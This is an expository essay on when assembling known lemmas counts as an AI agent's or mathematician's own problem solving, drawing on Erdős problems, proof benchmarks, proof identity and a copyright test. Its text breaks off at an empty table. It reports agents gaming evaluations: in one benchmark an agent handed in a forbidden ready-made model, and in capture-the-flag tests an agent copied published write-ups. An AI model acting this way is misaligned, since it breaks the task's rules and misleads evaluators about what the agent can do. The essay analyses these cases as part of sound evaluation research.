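# When assembling known results counts as original problem solving

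## The claim that lemmas may be recalled but finished solutions may not

A mathematical proof leads from accepted facts to a conclusion through steps that each follow from what came before. Almost all proofs build on earlier results rather than starting from the axioms. These include theorems, which are the established results of the subject, and lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to something else. Mathematicians also share general techniques for attacking a problem, such as assuming the opposite of what one wants to prove and deriving a contradiction. A student in an examination may use all of these but may not copy a neighbour's answer.

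People who build and test AI agents face a similar question. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Its designer may want it to solve a problem by its own reasoning rather than find an existing solution. But an agent that could use no earlier mathematics could not get started, so an instruction to do its own work must also specify which known results it may use. A natural proposal is the *reuse rule*, which allows the agent to recall components and forbids only the wholesale reuse of a finished solution.

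A *component* is a known lemma, theorem, definition or technique that a solver brings to a problem. A *finished solution* is an existing argument that already settles the problem, or settles it after routine changes. The *integration step* is choosing components and combining them into a solution. If the solver carried out that step itself, the solution is the solver's *own work*, even if someone else had already done the same.

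### Why a designer would want the rule

Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Its training data includes a large share of published mathematics, so the model may be able to write out a lemma or a whole proof from memory. Agents can also look things up while they work (retrieval). An agent can therefore often obtain a finished solution, and using it will satisfy any goal that specifies only the result.

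*Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. "Have a correct proof by Friday" describes a future state, which an agent can reach by reasoning, copying or giving the job to someone else. "Work the proof out yourself" instead restricts how the agent gets the proof.

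*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to improve a small base language model by training it further, and forbade them to hand in a different model. After repeated failures, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 handed in a version that the small model's own makers had already trained further, and cited the failures as its reason in a note in its script. The temptation is easy to understand, since the makers' versions averaged 51.1% on the benchmark and the best agent reached 23.2%. Downloading the better model would have been right for a customer who just needed one that worked. It was wrong here only because the benchmark was designed to test whether agents can do the training.

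In mathematics, too, a test of ability has to measure what the solver can do. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found references that already solved them, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Finding such references is useful, but it measures skill at searching the literature. Four months later, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved. Most of the help was still literature search. In many cases, though, language models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician,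 and in at least two a model had built an original proof with little human input. Under the reuse rule, solutions that combine existing theorems also count as the model's own work if the model, rather than the mathematician, combined them.

Benchmarks with public questions are especially vulnerable because an agent that searches the web may find the answer itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes the remaining task as trivial extraction. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate problem solving from search by choosing ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had answered but never published. This choice in effect enforces the reuse rule, because AI systems were free to use the internet and could draw on every published component, but there should have been no finished solution to find. However,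 Howlett reports that a partial proof for the question from Martin Hairer, one of the team, soon surfaced in an archived copy of Hairer's website.

Another reason comes from training, in which developers improve models by rewarding good output. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares giving feedback on the final result (outcome supervision) with giving it on each step of the reasoning (process supervision). Process supervision did significantly better on a set of mathematics problems, even when OpenAI judged by results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, adds a safety argument. Powerful systems that learn from outcomes will have an incentive to game whatever measures the outcome, so it is safer to build systems whose steps people understand and can judge one by one. *Thoughts on process based supervision*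 recounts that the writer Holden Karnofsky, who took up the idea, credited it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

This part of alignment writing comes closest to the reuse rule, but it does not contain the rule, and grading steps would not enforce it. A proof recited from memory has flawless steps, so a grader who checks each one will give it full marks. Training on such marks may strengthen recitation, which does not help with a problem that nobody has solved.

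The alignment literature seems to contain no early statement of the rule, so it is fairest not to attribute it to anyone. A very similar rule appears in computer security. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) studies agents in "capture the flag" contests, where players solve security puzzles to find a hidden string of text. It treats searching the web for relevant techniques and related cases as a normal part of play, but counts relying on a published write-up of the puzzle as cheating, since a write-up usually explains the key steps. Adding web search to an agent raised its success rate on a collection of old puzzles from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs showed the agent copying answers and using write-ups.

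Lee and colleagues also gave an agent the rule as an instruction. They told it to use no prior knowledge of the particular puzzle and to rely on its own reasoning, though they meant to leave its general knowledge of security available. Success fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They take the drop as a sign that the agent had been recalling or reconstructing known solutions. That is plausible, but the agent may also have held back knowledge it was allowed to use, and the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

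### A problem and its proof

Purdue University's *Problem of the Week Solution of Problem No. 5 (Fall 2012 Series)* (2012) contains a small problem that makes the rule easier to examine. The task is to show that among any n+1 of the whole numbers from 1 to 2n, one divides another.

The proof has four steps.

1. Take any number and halve it until the result is odd. The number 12 becomes 6 and then 3, so 12 = 2² × 3. Every whole number is in this way a power of 2 times an odd number, its odd part. (An odd number is its own odd part, with 2⁰ = 1 in front.)
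2. The odd part of a number between 1 and 2n must be one of 1, 3, 5, ..., 2n−1. There are exactly n of these.
3. There are n+1 chosen numbers and only n possible odd parts, so two of the chosen numbers share an odd part. This is the pigeonhole principle: if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two items.
4. Call the shared odd part m. The two numbers are 2ᵃ × m and 2ᵇ × m, with a smaller than b. Dividing the larger by the smaller leaves 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ, a whole number, so the smaller divides the larger.

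For n = 5, the six numbers {4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10} have odd parts 1, 5, 3, 7, 9 and 5, in that order. The numbers 5 and 10 share the odd part 5, and 5 divides 10. This is the only pair in the set where one number divides the other. Five numbers would not be enough, since none of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 divides another.

In *More than half of the integers from {1, 2, ..., 2n}*, Bogomolny handles the case n = 10 by sorting the numbers from 1 to 20 into ten groups, one for each odd part. The group for 1 is {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, the group for 3 is {3, 6, 12}, and 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 each have a group to themselves. Someone trying to avoid a pair in which one number divides the other can take at most one number from each group, so an eleventh number must come from a group already used.

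The argument uses two components: the factorisation of each number into a power of 2 and an odd part, and the pigeonhole principle, which was in print by 1622. Neither is about picking numbers so that one divides another. The integration step is to use the odd parts as the boxes, and the rest of the proof is routine after that.

People or AI systems can write proofs like this one as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Mathlib is Lean's large shared library of mathematics that has already been checked. The essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* compares the lines of such a proof to moves in a game, which the player wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. A Lean author who needs the pigeonhole principle calls it from Mathlib by name, and nobody considers that cheating. But if someone had added the divisibility theorem to the library, a single line citing it would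 also pass the check.

A Lean check therefore establishes that a proof is correct, but not where it came from. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that novelty and human contribution need their own evidence. In January 2026, for example, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728, with GPT-5.2 Pro contributing to the argument. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution on record. The evidence for "no earlier solution" is that people searched and found none, and according to the paper, one may still exist.

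### Three solvers

Now give the divisibility problem to three solvers.

The *assembler* has never seen the problem before. It recalls the pigeonhole principle and the factorisation, tries a few approaches, notices that the chosen numbers outnumber the possible odd parts by one, and writes the proof.

The *reciter* has met the problem. It recognises the wording and writes down the proof that it remembers, start to finish.

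The *translator* knows the same proof but has a different problem to solve. It must show that among any 2n+1 of the numbers from 1 to 3n, one is another multiplied by a power of 3. It goes through the proof it knows and changes each part to match. Halving until the result is odd becomes dividing by 3 until 3 no longer goes in. The odd parts become the numbers up to 3n that are not multiples of 3, and there are 2n of those. With 2n+1 numbers and 2n boxes, two numbers share a box, and the larger is the smaller times a power of 3. (Had the question asked only for one number to divide another, the translator would have had even less to do, because the original theorem already guarantees that.)

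Under the reuse rule, a solver that recalls only components and assembles them itself has done original problem solving, while one that recalls the finished solution has not. Both may produce identical text, so the text alone cannot show whether the solving was original. That depends on *provenance*, the history of how the solution was produced, including what the solver had seen, and this history is hard to trace inside a language model.

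The translator is harder to classify. In its favour, no text it had seen settles the problem about powers of 3, and it had to work out that the number of boxes changes from n to 2n. But the definition of a finished solution includes arguments that need only routine changes, and replacing 2 with 3 looks very routine. The translator also reused unchanged the idea of sorting numbers into boxes by their remainders.

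Translating a solution from one problem to a similar one is not always such a small step. Scholes (2002) comments on a competition problem about chains of numbers in which each divides the next. Its proof is almost identical to that of an older theorem of Erdős and Szekeres about increasing and decreasing sequences. Scholes finds the problem trivial for anyone who knows the theorem and hard for anyone else. A solver who knows the theorem mainly has to notice that a question about divisibility has the same structure as a question about order.

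*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished problems. One came from the geometer Richard Schwartz, who had already published a solution to an analogous problem. Three systems solved the new problem, all by translating the published proof. Several of the solutions followed Schwartz's paper line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. The organisers remark that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism, but they still describe the problem as solved.

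While choosing the problems, however, the same organisers had dropped two candidates. They dropped one because an AI system immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other, at its author's request, because a search found a reference from which it followed quickly. They kept Schwartz's problem because the screening models, given 30 minutes for each attempt, failed to solve it. The screening models' abilities therefore determined whether a step from the literature was short enough to disqualify a problem or long enough to earn credit.

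### What a defender of the rule must answer

Suppose someone publishes a lemma stating that among any n+1 numbers from 1 to 2n, two have the same odd part. A solver who recalls this lemma needs one more line to finish the divisibility problem. A defender of the rule needs a way to decide whether the solver has recalled a component or a finished solution, and it can't depend on what someone chose to publish as a lemma.

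If the proof with 3 is the same as the proof with 2, then the translator reused a finished solution, and a defender of the claim has to explain how much a solution can change before it counts as a different one.

Another question is whom a solution must be new to. Purdue University printed a proof by Steve Spindler of Chicago and credited 25 other people with solving the problem. The problem had already appeared in at least two books, so none of the solvers was first. Under the rule, all that matters is whether each of them worked out the proof or had read it somewhere, and the list of names doesn't show which.

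A beginner may need an afternoon to think of using odd parts as the boxes in a pigeonhole argument, while a practised problem solver does it at once. If combining recalled lemmas takes no thought, it is unclear why it should earn more credit than recalling the finished solution. Anyone who defends the distinction has to explain when combining lemmas is an achievement, and by whose standards.

All of this assumes someone can find out what the solver did. An examiner usually has the finished proof and perhaps a log of the work. Can the examiner tell from either one whether an integration step took place, reliably enough to pass one agent and fail another?

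## What separates a component from a finished solution

The argument for the reuse rule has four steps.

1. Every solver starts from material it has learned.
2. A ban on all recall would therefore leave no original work by anyone.
3. A finished solution leaves the solver nothing to work out.
4. So the line between permitted and forbidden recall falls between components and finished solutions.

Every solver starts from learned material. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt: "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." So nobody could pass a test that banned all recall, but that doesn't make every component harmless. An examiner could allow everything in a first-year textbook and forbid every later theorem, and solvers would still have plenty to build with.

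A finished solution leaves nothing to work out only if the solver already knows which problem it settles, as the reciter does. Otherwise, someone has to recognise it as a solution. Erdős problem 1089 asks how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bannai and Bannai had answered it in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Similarly, an example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed only decades later. Readers of those papers had a finished solution but still had to notice which problem it solved.

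An incomplete solution can leave much more work to do. A proof sketch found on Martin Hairer's old website was of little use to the language models in the First Proof test. According to Howlett, the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

Even with that repair, the conclusion does not follow. The argument shows that a solver must be allowed some components and that a recognised finished solution earns no credit for original work. It does not settle the cases in between, such as theorems from which the answer follows in one line, detailed outlines, and techniques so complete that applying them is routine.

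### One theorem, two roles

Erdős's problem 705 concerns drawings made by taking finitely many points in the plane and joining every two that are exactly one unit apart. He asked whether there is some length such that, if a drawing has no loops shorter than that, three colours are always enough to give joined points different colours. Bloom's website still listed the problem as open in December 2025, when Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built at Google DeepMind, on all 700 problems with that label. Aletheia cited a theorem that Paul O'Donnell had published in 2000, which shows that for any length, some drawing of this kind has no loops that short and still needs four colours. Given this theorem, the proof that the answer is no takes one sentence.

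O'Donnell's result is a theorem, so it is a component under the wording of the reuse rule. It is also a finished solution to problem 705, but for another question about colourings it might be only one of ten lemmas needed. So nobody can sort theorems permanently into components and finished solutions. A defender of the rule can accept this, since a solution is always a solution to a particular problem. But an examiner then can't issue a general list of permitted lemmas without checking each one against the problem.

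There are good reasons to think that an agent that produces O'Donnell's theorem has achieved something. Feng and colleagues explain that "open" on the website means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. An agent that finds one has succeeded where that search failed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the published solutions that the model found for ten Erdős problems as results in their own right, and points out that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. The longest and hardest stage of the Aletheia project was finding out whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended question.

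The argument against counting retrieval as original problem solving is that finding a published solution is a different achievement from working one out. Aletheia addressed 13 of the 700 problems. Five of its solutions seemed new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in print. *From Solvers to Research* does not treat 13 in 700 as a success rate for proving things, partly because the 13 include retrieved solutions. Keeping the two achievements separate is the better answer for the reuse rule, since citing O'Donnell's theorem is very weak evidence that an agent can reason its way to a result.

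Problem 652 is harder to judge. Take n points in the plane and count, for each point, how many different distances separate it from the others. Suppose that k of the points have counts below α√n, for some number α. Erdős asked whether α must grow without limit as k grows. Aletheia proved that it must:

1. Around each of the k points, draw a circle for every distance in its count. This gives fewer than kα√n circles.
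2. Each of the other n−k points lies on k of these circles, one around each centre. So there are at least k(n−k) cases of a point lying on a circle.
3. A theorem of Pach and Sharir limits how often this can happen. With n points and c circles, the number of cases is at most a constant times n^(3/5) × c^(4/5) + n + c.
4. Put in kα√n for c, divide by n and let n grow. What remains is that k is at most a constant times (kα)^(4/5) + 1, so α must grow at least as fast as the fourth root of k.

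The theorem about points and curves supplies most of the proof, but someone had to think of drawing the circles. Feng and colleagues call the proof an immediate reduction to known results, but class it as an "autonomous resolution". They call the answer to problem 333 an immediate consequence of a 1977 theorem by Erdős and D. J. Newman, and class it as "literature identification", although the theorem covers only finite sets and the problem needs an infinite one. Perhaps this is because the 1977 paper already mentions how to extend the result. They classify the two solutions differently even though each is one short step from a published theorem.

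The same trouble can arise when two theorems are combined. Problem 281 starts from an endless list of step lengths, with one arithmetic progression for each (for step length 3, this could be 1, 4, 7 and so on in both directions). Wherever the progressions start, together they cover all whole numbers except a vanishing share. The problem is whether some fixed number of them, taken from the front of the list, must already cover all but a tiny share, wherever they start. Rogers' theorem, as stated in Kucheriaviy's *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings* (2026), shows that a finite collection of progressions with given step lengths covers least when all of them pass through 0. For example, the multiples of 2 and of 4 together cover half of all numbers, but shifting the multiples of 4 by one raises that to three quarters. So only progressions through 0 need checking, and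 an older theorem of Davenport and Erdős shows that the answer for those is yes.

Rogers had passed his theorem to Halberstam and Roth, who printed it in a book. GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281 by another route, which the mathematician Terence Tao called "rather different" from earlier proofs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues list the problem in one place as solved autonomously by AI, and in another as a case where the AI's work proved redundant with the literature. Neither Rogers' theorem nor Davenport and Erdős's settles the problem alone. Whether a finished solution already existed depends on whether two known theorems that take two sentences to join count as a finished solution.

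### From reciting a proof to using a technique

Finished solutions also shade into components by degrees. The divisibility problem (among any n+1 of the numbers from 1 to 2n, one divides another) allows a series like this:

1. The solver remembers the whole proof and writes it down.
2. It remembers the proof for the numbers from 1 to 100, where any 51 must contain such a pair, and writes n wherever the proof had 50.
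3. It remembers the proof and adapts a step to a neighbouring problem, as the translator did when it divided by 3 instead of 2.
4. It has a detailed outline (sort the numbers by odd part, count the odd parts, apply the pigeonhole principle) and supplies the details.
5. It knows the pigeonhole principle and has to find the boxes itself.

Researchers who test language models already use parts of such a series. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), annotators altered existing problems in two ways. In the simple version they mostly changed numbers, so the old reasoning still worked. In the hard version they changed something the old method relied on, for instance by making a number too large for brute force or removing a symmetry.

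The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to which kind of change has occurred. Suppose the divisibility problem asked for two numbers with no common factor other than 1, instead of two where one divides the other. The question differs by a few words, but grouping numbers by their odd parts no longer helps. The boxes that work are the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 2n−1 and 2n. With n+1 numbers chosen from n pairs, both numbers in some pair must be chosen, and consecutive numbers have no common factor other than 1. Replacing 2 with 3 throughout the original proof changes more of the text but takes less thought than finding these pairs.

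The most natural place to cut the series is between the outline and the bare principle, because that is where the solver starts having to choose the boxes. But a teacher could add any number of hints between them. "Find a way to sort the numbers into n groups" reveals a little, and "ignore the factors of 2" reveals more. If the hints are graded finely enough, no two adjacent ones differ enough to justify passing one solver and failing the next. It also isn't obvious that the series is in the right order, because the translator has a complete proof for a different problem, while the solver with the outline has the key idea for this one.

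The line between a component and a finished solution is vague, but so are the boundaries of most useful words. Nobody can say which grain turns a pile of sand into a heap, yet ten thousand grains make a heap and three do not. Similarly, reciting a proof is clearly not one's own work, and building one from the pigeonhole principle alone clearly is. Vagueness therefore doesn't invalidate the distinction, but the more real cases fall near the boundary, the less the distinction helps an examiner.

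Few tasks in school mathematics require students to construct a method. Lithner (2017), in *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning*, cites a study of textbooks from twelve countries. Students could do 79% of the tasks by imitating a given procedure and another 13% by making minor changes to one, while 9% required them to construct a method. The 13% are hard to classify because the given procedure almost solves the task but still has to be changed.

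The Erdős problems that AI systems have solved are harder to classify. Problem 659 asks for a set of points with few different distances overall, but at least three among any four points. Aletheia's proof rules out each of six ways that four points could break this condition. Feng and colleagues later found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which omitted one of the six cases. The post could be considered either a finished solution in need of a routine repair or a detailed outline. Feng and colleagues count Aletheia's proof as an independent rediscovery, after checking that the agent's log contained no visit to the blog.

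An examiner can try to avoid borderline cases by choosing problems that are unlikely to be solved with known techniques. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 of the 652 problems then open on the website, picked for interest and apparent difficulty, so that a solution would very probably contain important new ideas and not just slight changes to existing techniques. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored 0%, each with a budget of $300 per problem. The few successes are valuable evidence, but the scores don't distinguish the other four systems from one another.

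Comparing agents of ordinary strength therefore requires problems from the blurred area between component and finished solution, and a line dividing that area. The line's exact position will be arbitrary, like a speed limit, but that is acceptable if the examiner sets it beforehand and doesn't read much into a result that falls just to one side.

### When the technique does the thinking

The reuse rule permits all techniques, but a technique can contain nearly everything that is difficult about a problem. In *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning*, Lithner (2012) distinguishes pupils who recall a complete answer from pupils who recall a procedure and apply it to new numbers. The second group has not seen the answer before, but the procedure takes care of all the conceptually difficult parts and leaves them only the easy ones. Lithner's most extreme example is that seven-year-olds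 can quite easily learn to differentiate simple polynomials. This would earn them some marks in an examination at the end of secondary school, even though they would have no idea what a derivative is.

As worded, the reuse rule wrongly counts these children's work as original problem solving, because they recall a technique and not a finished solution. A defender may answer that the children have no integration step to carry out, since they know only one procedure and the task calls for it. This is a good answer, but it gives up the proposed line between techniques and finished solutions. The children's work doesn't qualify because they had so little to decide, and it makes no difference whether they recalled a technique or a solution.

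Kevin Barreto, who worked on the AI solution of Erdős problem 728 and is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments, as do those for problems 205, 401 and 729. The proofs for 401, 728 and 729 appear to be inspired by work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. These proofs therefore had a template, although there was no known finished solution to copy.

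Other AI proofs used their methods more freely. Aletheia's proof for problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational, relies on a classical idea about the tail of a series, but Feng and colleagues could not identify an earlier argument that directly inspired it. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a solution that GPT-5.4 Pro produced from a single prompt, using a method that seems entirely new to problems of its kind. In all of these cases the solver used a technique, so the rule can't distinguish between them.

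The standard advice on solving problems seems to favour the translator. Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), the best-known guide to the subject, tells readers to look for related problems that someone has already solved. UCLA's *George Polya's tips for problem solving* reproduces the questions he suggests asking about such a problem: "Could you use it? Could you use its result? Could you use its method?" The translator did this with the proof about powers of 2, so a rule against it would seem to forbid what good teachers recommend.

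Pólya wanted to help students reach a solution, whereas an examiner wants to know what a student contributed. Pólya's list of questions includes "Have you seen it before?", and a solver who answers yes may end up reciting a known solution. So the list doesn't establish that every use of a related problem is the student's own work, though it does show that a rule against all such use would be far too strict.

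Finding a related problem can still leave much work to do, as a story in Ian Stewart's foreword to Pólya shows. A colleague of Stewart's noticed that a system from astronomy had eight repeating motions, five stable and three unstable, and that the same numbers appear in Hopf bifurcation, a theory of how steady systems begin to wobble. The known argument did not carry over, because repeating motions in systems like the astronomical one do not arise by Hopf bifurcation. Explaining the match took a research programme that had already run for three years when Stewart wrote. Later the group found a simple textbook trick that turns one problem into the other. Stewart thinks that if they had known it at the start, they would probably have decided there was nothing interesting to find.

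In Stewart's story, someone had to find the related problem by having both systems in mind and seeing the resemblance, then get past the point where it broke down. The translator already knew its related problem, which resembled the new one in every line, with no such point to get past.

### Measuring the work that is left

If the line between components and finished solutions fails, a defender can ask how much work the solver still had to do after recalling the material. The simplest measure is the number of steps left. This works well for O'Donnell's theorem, since anyone who recalls it needs only one more sentence to finish the solution.

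Counting steps is misleading when the steps are mechanical. Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* compares ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. The mathematician Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A computer can add the numbers one after another, which takes many more steps and doesn't use any relationship between the numbers. Mathematicians don't count steps either when they talk among themselves. Stewart describes a group that agrees a problem is "solved" once they have the main idea, even if a twenty-page calculation remains.

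A better measure is how many possibilities a solver would still have to consider before finding the right way to continue. Choosing odd parts as the boxes takes one line of the divisibility proof, but a beginner may try many other ways of sorting the numbers first. Twenty pages of calculation may require almost no such choices. This measure also explains the case of the seven-year-olds, whose procedure fixes each step in advance.

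How much search a problem requires depends on who is solving it. Stewart gives a puzzle about connecting kitchen appliances to sockets without crossing the cables. Most people find it quite hard, but topologists, who study shapes that can stretch and bend, see at once that it must have a solution. Lithner makes a similar point about school tasks. Finding how many outfits three pairs of trousers and four shirts allow may be a problem for a nine-year-old but routine for a thirteen-year-old. So an examiner who measures search has to specify which solver the measure refers to.

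The third proposal avoids this by considering the recalled item's history. It forbids anything that someone had already aimed at the problem in hand and permits everything else. The pigeonhole principle is therefore allowed and a published solution is not, whoever is solving the problem. But a result aimed at a problem can be less useful for solving it than one that was not. Bannai and Bannai's remark completely answers Erdős's question, although they did not aim it at that question. Hairer wrote his sketch for the First Proof question itself, and the models could not complete it. This test would permit the remark and forbid the sketch, even though the remark left far less to do.

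Applied to the three solvers from the divisibility problem, the proposals give these verdicts:

| Solver | Steps left | Search left | Aim of the recalled item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler (recalls the factorisation and the pigeonhole principle) | Nearly the whole proof: own work | Finding the boxes: own work, at least for a beginner | General mathematics: own work |
| Reciter (recalls the proof) | None: reuse | None: reuse | This very problem: reuse |
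| Translator (recalls the proof for 2 and needs one for 3) | A small change to every step: own work | Almost none: reuse | A different problem: own work |

The proposals give the same verdict on the reciter, and on the assembler if the assembler is a beginner. Under the measure of search, even the assembler loses credit if they are a practised solver who sees the odd parts at once, which will strike many people as harsh. The proposals give different verdicts on the translator. A defender of the aim test could extend the ban to the translator by forbidding items aimed at "nearly the same" problem, but would then have to say how similar the problems must be for the ban to apply.

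Judging by search gives the most sensible result for the translator, and it is the only one of the three approaches that takes into account what was difficult. It would replace the reuse rule with one that lets a solver recall anything, as long as a named *baseline solver* would fail to complete the search that remains. The organisers of First Proof's second batch came close to this when they used their screening models to decide whether to keep Schwartz's problem. With those models as the baseline, translating Schwartz's published proof counts as the solver's own work, but replacing 2 with 3 in the divisibility proof almost certainly would not.

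## When two solutions are the same solution

An examiner who says that a solver reused a finished solution claims that the new solution is the same as an old one. Nobody disputes that claim if the texts match word for word. But a solver can reword a proof, rename its variables, reorder its steps or adapt it to another problem, and enough of these changes will produce a different proof. The reuse rule therefore needs a standard for deciding when two solutions are the same.

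### From the same words to the same idea

The strictest standard counts two solutions as the same only if their wording is identical, so it misses someone who copies a solution but changes a sentence. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* contrasts this with the loosest standard, under which two proofs are the same if they prove the same statement. All correct answers to an exam question would then count as the same solution, so a useful standard has to lie between the two.

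One such standard ignores the choice of names. If one proof calls the shared odd part m and another calls it k, a computer can easily detect the match. But this standard still counts two proofs as different if they take the same two independent steps in opposite orders, or if the only difference is that one makes an unnecessary detour.

In proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects, normalisation is a method for removing detours from a proof. Suppose a proof shows that k × (k+1) is even for every whole number k, and then uses this only for k = 7. Normalisation replaces the general argument with the same argument about 7 × 8. A proof with no detours is in normal form. In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed that two formal proofs represent the same proof exactly when they have the same normal form. *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*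 compares this conjecture to Church's Thesis, which equates the everyday notion of computation with a precise mathematical one. Nobody should expect a formal proof of either, because each connects a precise notion to an informal one.

Even if Prawitz was right, normalisation removes information that the reuse rule needs. Proving a lemma and then applying it is a detour, so normalisation writes the lemma's proof into the main argument. One solver of the divisibility problem might recall the lemma about shared odd parts, along with its proof, while another works out the whole argument. Their proofs can have the same normal form, although only the second solver came up with the boxes.

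The method also compares only proofs with the same assumptions and conclusion. The translator's theorem is about powers of 3, so its proof can never count as the same as the proof about powers of 2, however closely it follows that proof.

Mathematicians who call two proofs "essentially the same" usually mean that the proofs share a key idea, though the shared idea can be hard to see. Euclid showed that the prime numbers never run out by multiplying together any list of primes and adding 1. The result has a prime factor that is not on the list. In 1955 Hillel Furstenberg proved the same theorem using topology, which seems to have nothing to do with multiplying primes. But logicians can compare proofs by extracting concrete information from them, such as a way to find another prime, and *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) notes that by this measure Furstenberg's proof is the same as Euclid's.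 It would still be odd to accuse Furstenberg of reusing a finished solution, since finding the topological version took an idea of its own. Other methods, such as comparing which earlier theorems two proofs cite, can measure how close the proofs are, but someone still has to decide how close they must be to count as the same solution.

### Two proofs about the square root of 2

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 unsolved problems. He left out a 24th, which stayed in his notebooks until Thiele published it in 2003 in *Hilbert’s Twenty-Fourth Problem*. The problem is mainly how to tell which proof of a theorem is the simplest. But Hilbert also wrote that anyone with two proofs must "keep going until you have derived each from the other", or until it is clear what different conditions and aids they use. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) points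 out that this is a separate problem, that of how to tell whether two proofs are essentially the same. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers put that question to the readers of his blog in 2007. Mathematicians make such judgements all the time and often agree, but they have no definition to appeal to.

We can try Hilbert's advice on two proofs that √2 is not a fraction. Both start by supposing that √2 = x/y for some positive whole numbers x and y, so x² = 2y².

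The halving proof, as Tychonievich (2011) presents it, goes like this:

1. Since x² is even, x is even. Write x as 2z.
2. Then 4z² = 2y², so y² = 2z², and y is even too.
3. Halve both x and y. The new numbers form the same fraction, so the argument applies to them as well, and so on forever. But nobody can halve a positive whole number forever and keep getting whole numbers.

In *870*, Chow (2021) quotes a discussion among logicians that includes the counting proof. Let F(n) be the number of times 2 divides n, so F(12) = 2. Multiplying two numbers adds their counts. The equation x² = 2y² therefore gives 2F(x) = 1 + 2F(y), which is impossible because the left side is even and the right side is odd.

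The two proofs differ in wording and steps, and only the halving proof repeats a step. But each round of halving removes one factor of 2 from x and one from y, and the counting proof counts all these factors at once. The counting proof also needs the fact that the product of two odd numbers is odd, to show that multiplying two numbers adds their counts of 2s. The halving proof uses the same fact to conclude that x is even because x² is. Each proof therefore leads easily to the other, and most mathematicians would probably call them essentially the same.

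A third proof shrinks the denominator without using even or odd numbers. If x/y equals √2, then so does (2y−x)/(x−y), because (2y−x)² = 2(x−y)² whenever x² = 2y². Since √2 lies between 1 and 2, the new denominator x−y is positive and smaller than y. So every fraction equal to √2 leads to another with a smaller denominator, which also can't go on forever.

Someone who thinks the key idea of the halving proof is an endless descent to smaller numbers will say it matches the shrinking proof, while someone who thinks the key idea is the factors of 2 will say it matches the counting proof. Yet the counting and shrinking proofs have almost nothing in common. If sharing a key idea is enough to count as reuse, two solvers could both be accused of reusing the halving proof even though no one would confuse their proofs with each other.

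The judge's ability matters too. *Only one proof*, a post from another discussion among logicians, suggests that differences between proofs look less significant to a more powerful intellect. Its example is the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Two teams proved it by computer, each by finding a set of configurations such that every map must contain at least one of them and no smallest counterexample could contain any. The post gives "Yes and no" as its answer to whether the two proofs are essentially the same.

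### A test from copyright law

Courts have had to compare works in a similar way. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a US appeals court considered a company, Altai, whose programmer had brought along source code from a former employer, Computer Associates. About 30% of one of Altai's programs came from that code. When Altai found out, it had other programmers write a new version without access to the copied code. The court had to decide whether this new version was still too similar to the original, even though none of the old code remained. It used a method with three steps:

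1. Abstraction: describe both programs at several levels, from their overall purpose down to individual lines of code.
2. Filtration: at each level, strike out whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, elements that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and material in the public domain.
3. Comparison: see how much of what is left in the original also appears in the other program, and how important it is.

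The court found that the new version did not infringe.

An examiner can use the same steps on mathematical proofs, with one large change. Copyright law strikes out ideas because it protects only their expression, whereas the reuse rule is mainly concerned with ideas. The examiner should therefore strike out only what is common stock. Applied to the translator, who carried the divisibility proof over from powers of 2 to powers of 3, the method gives this comparison:

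| Level | Original proof | Translator's proof | Common stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
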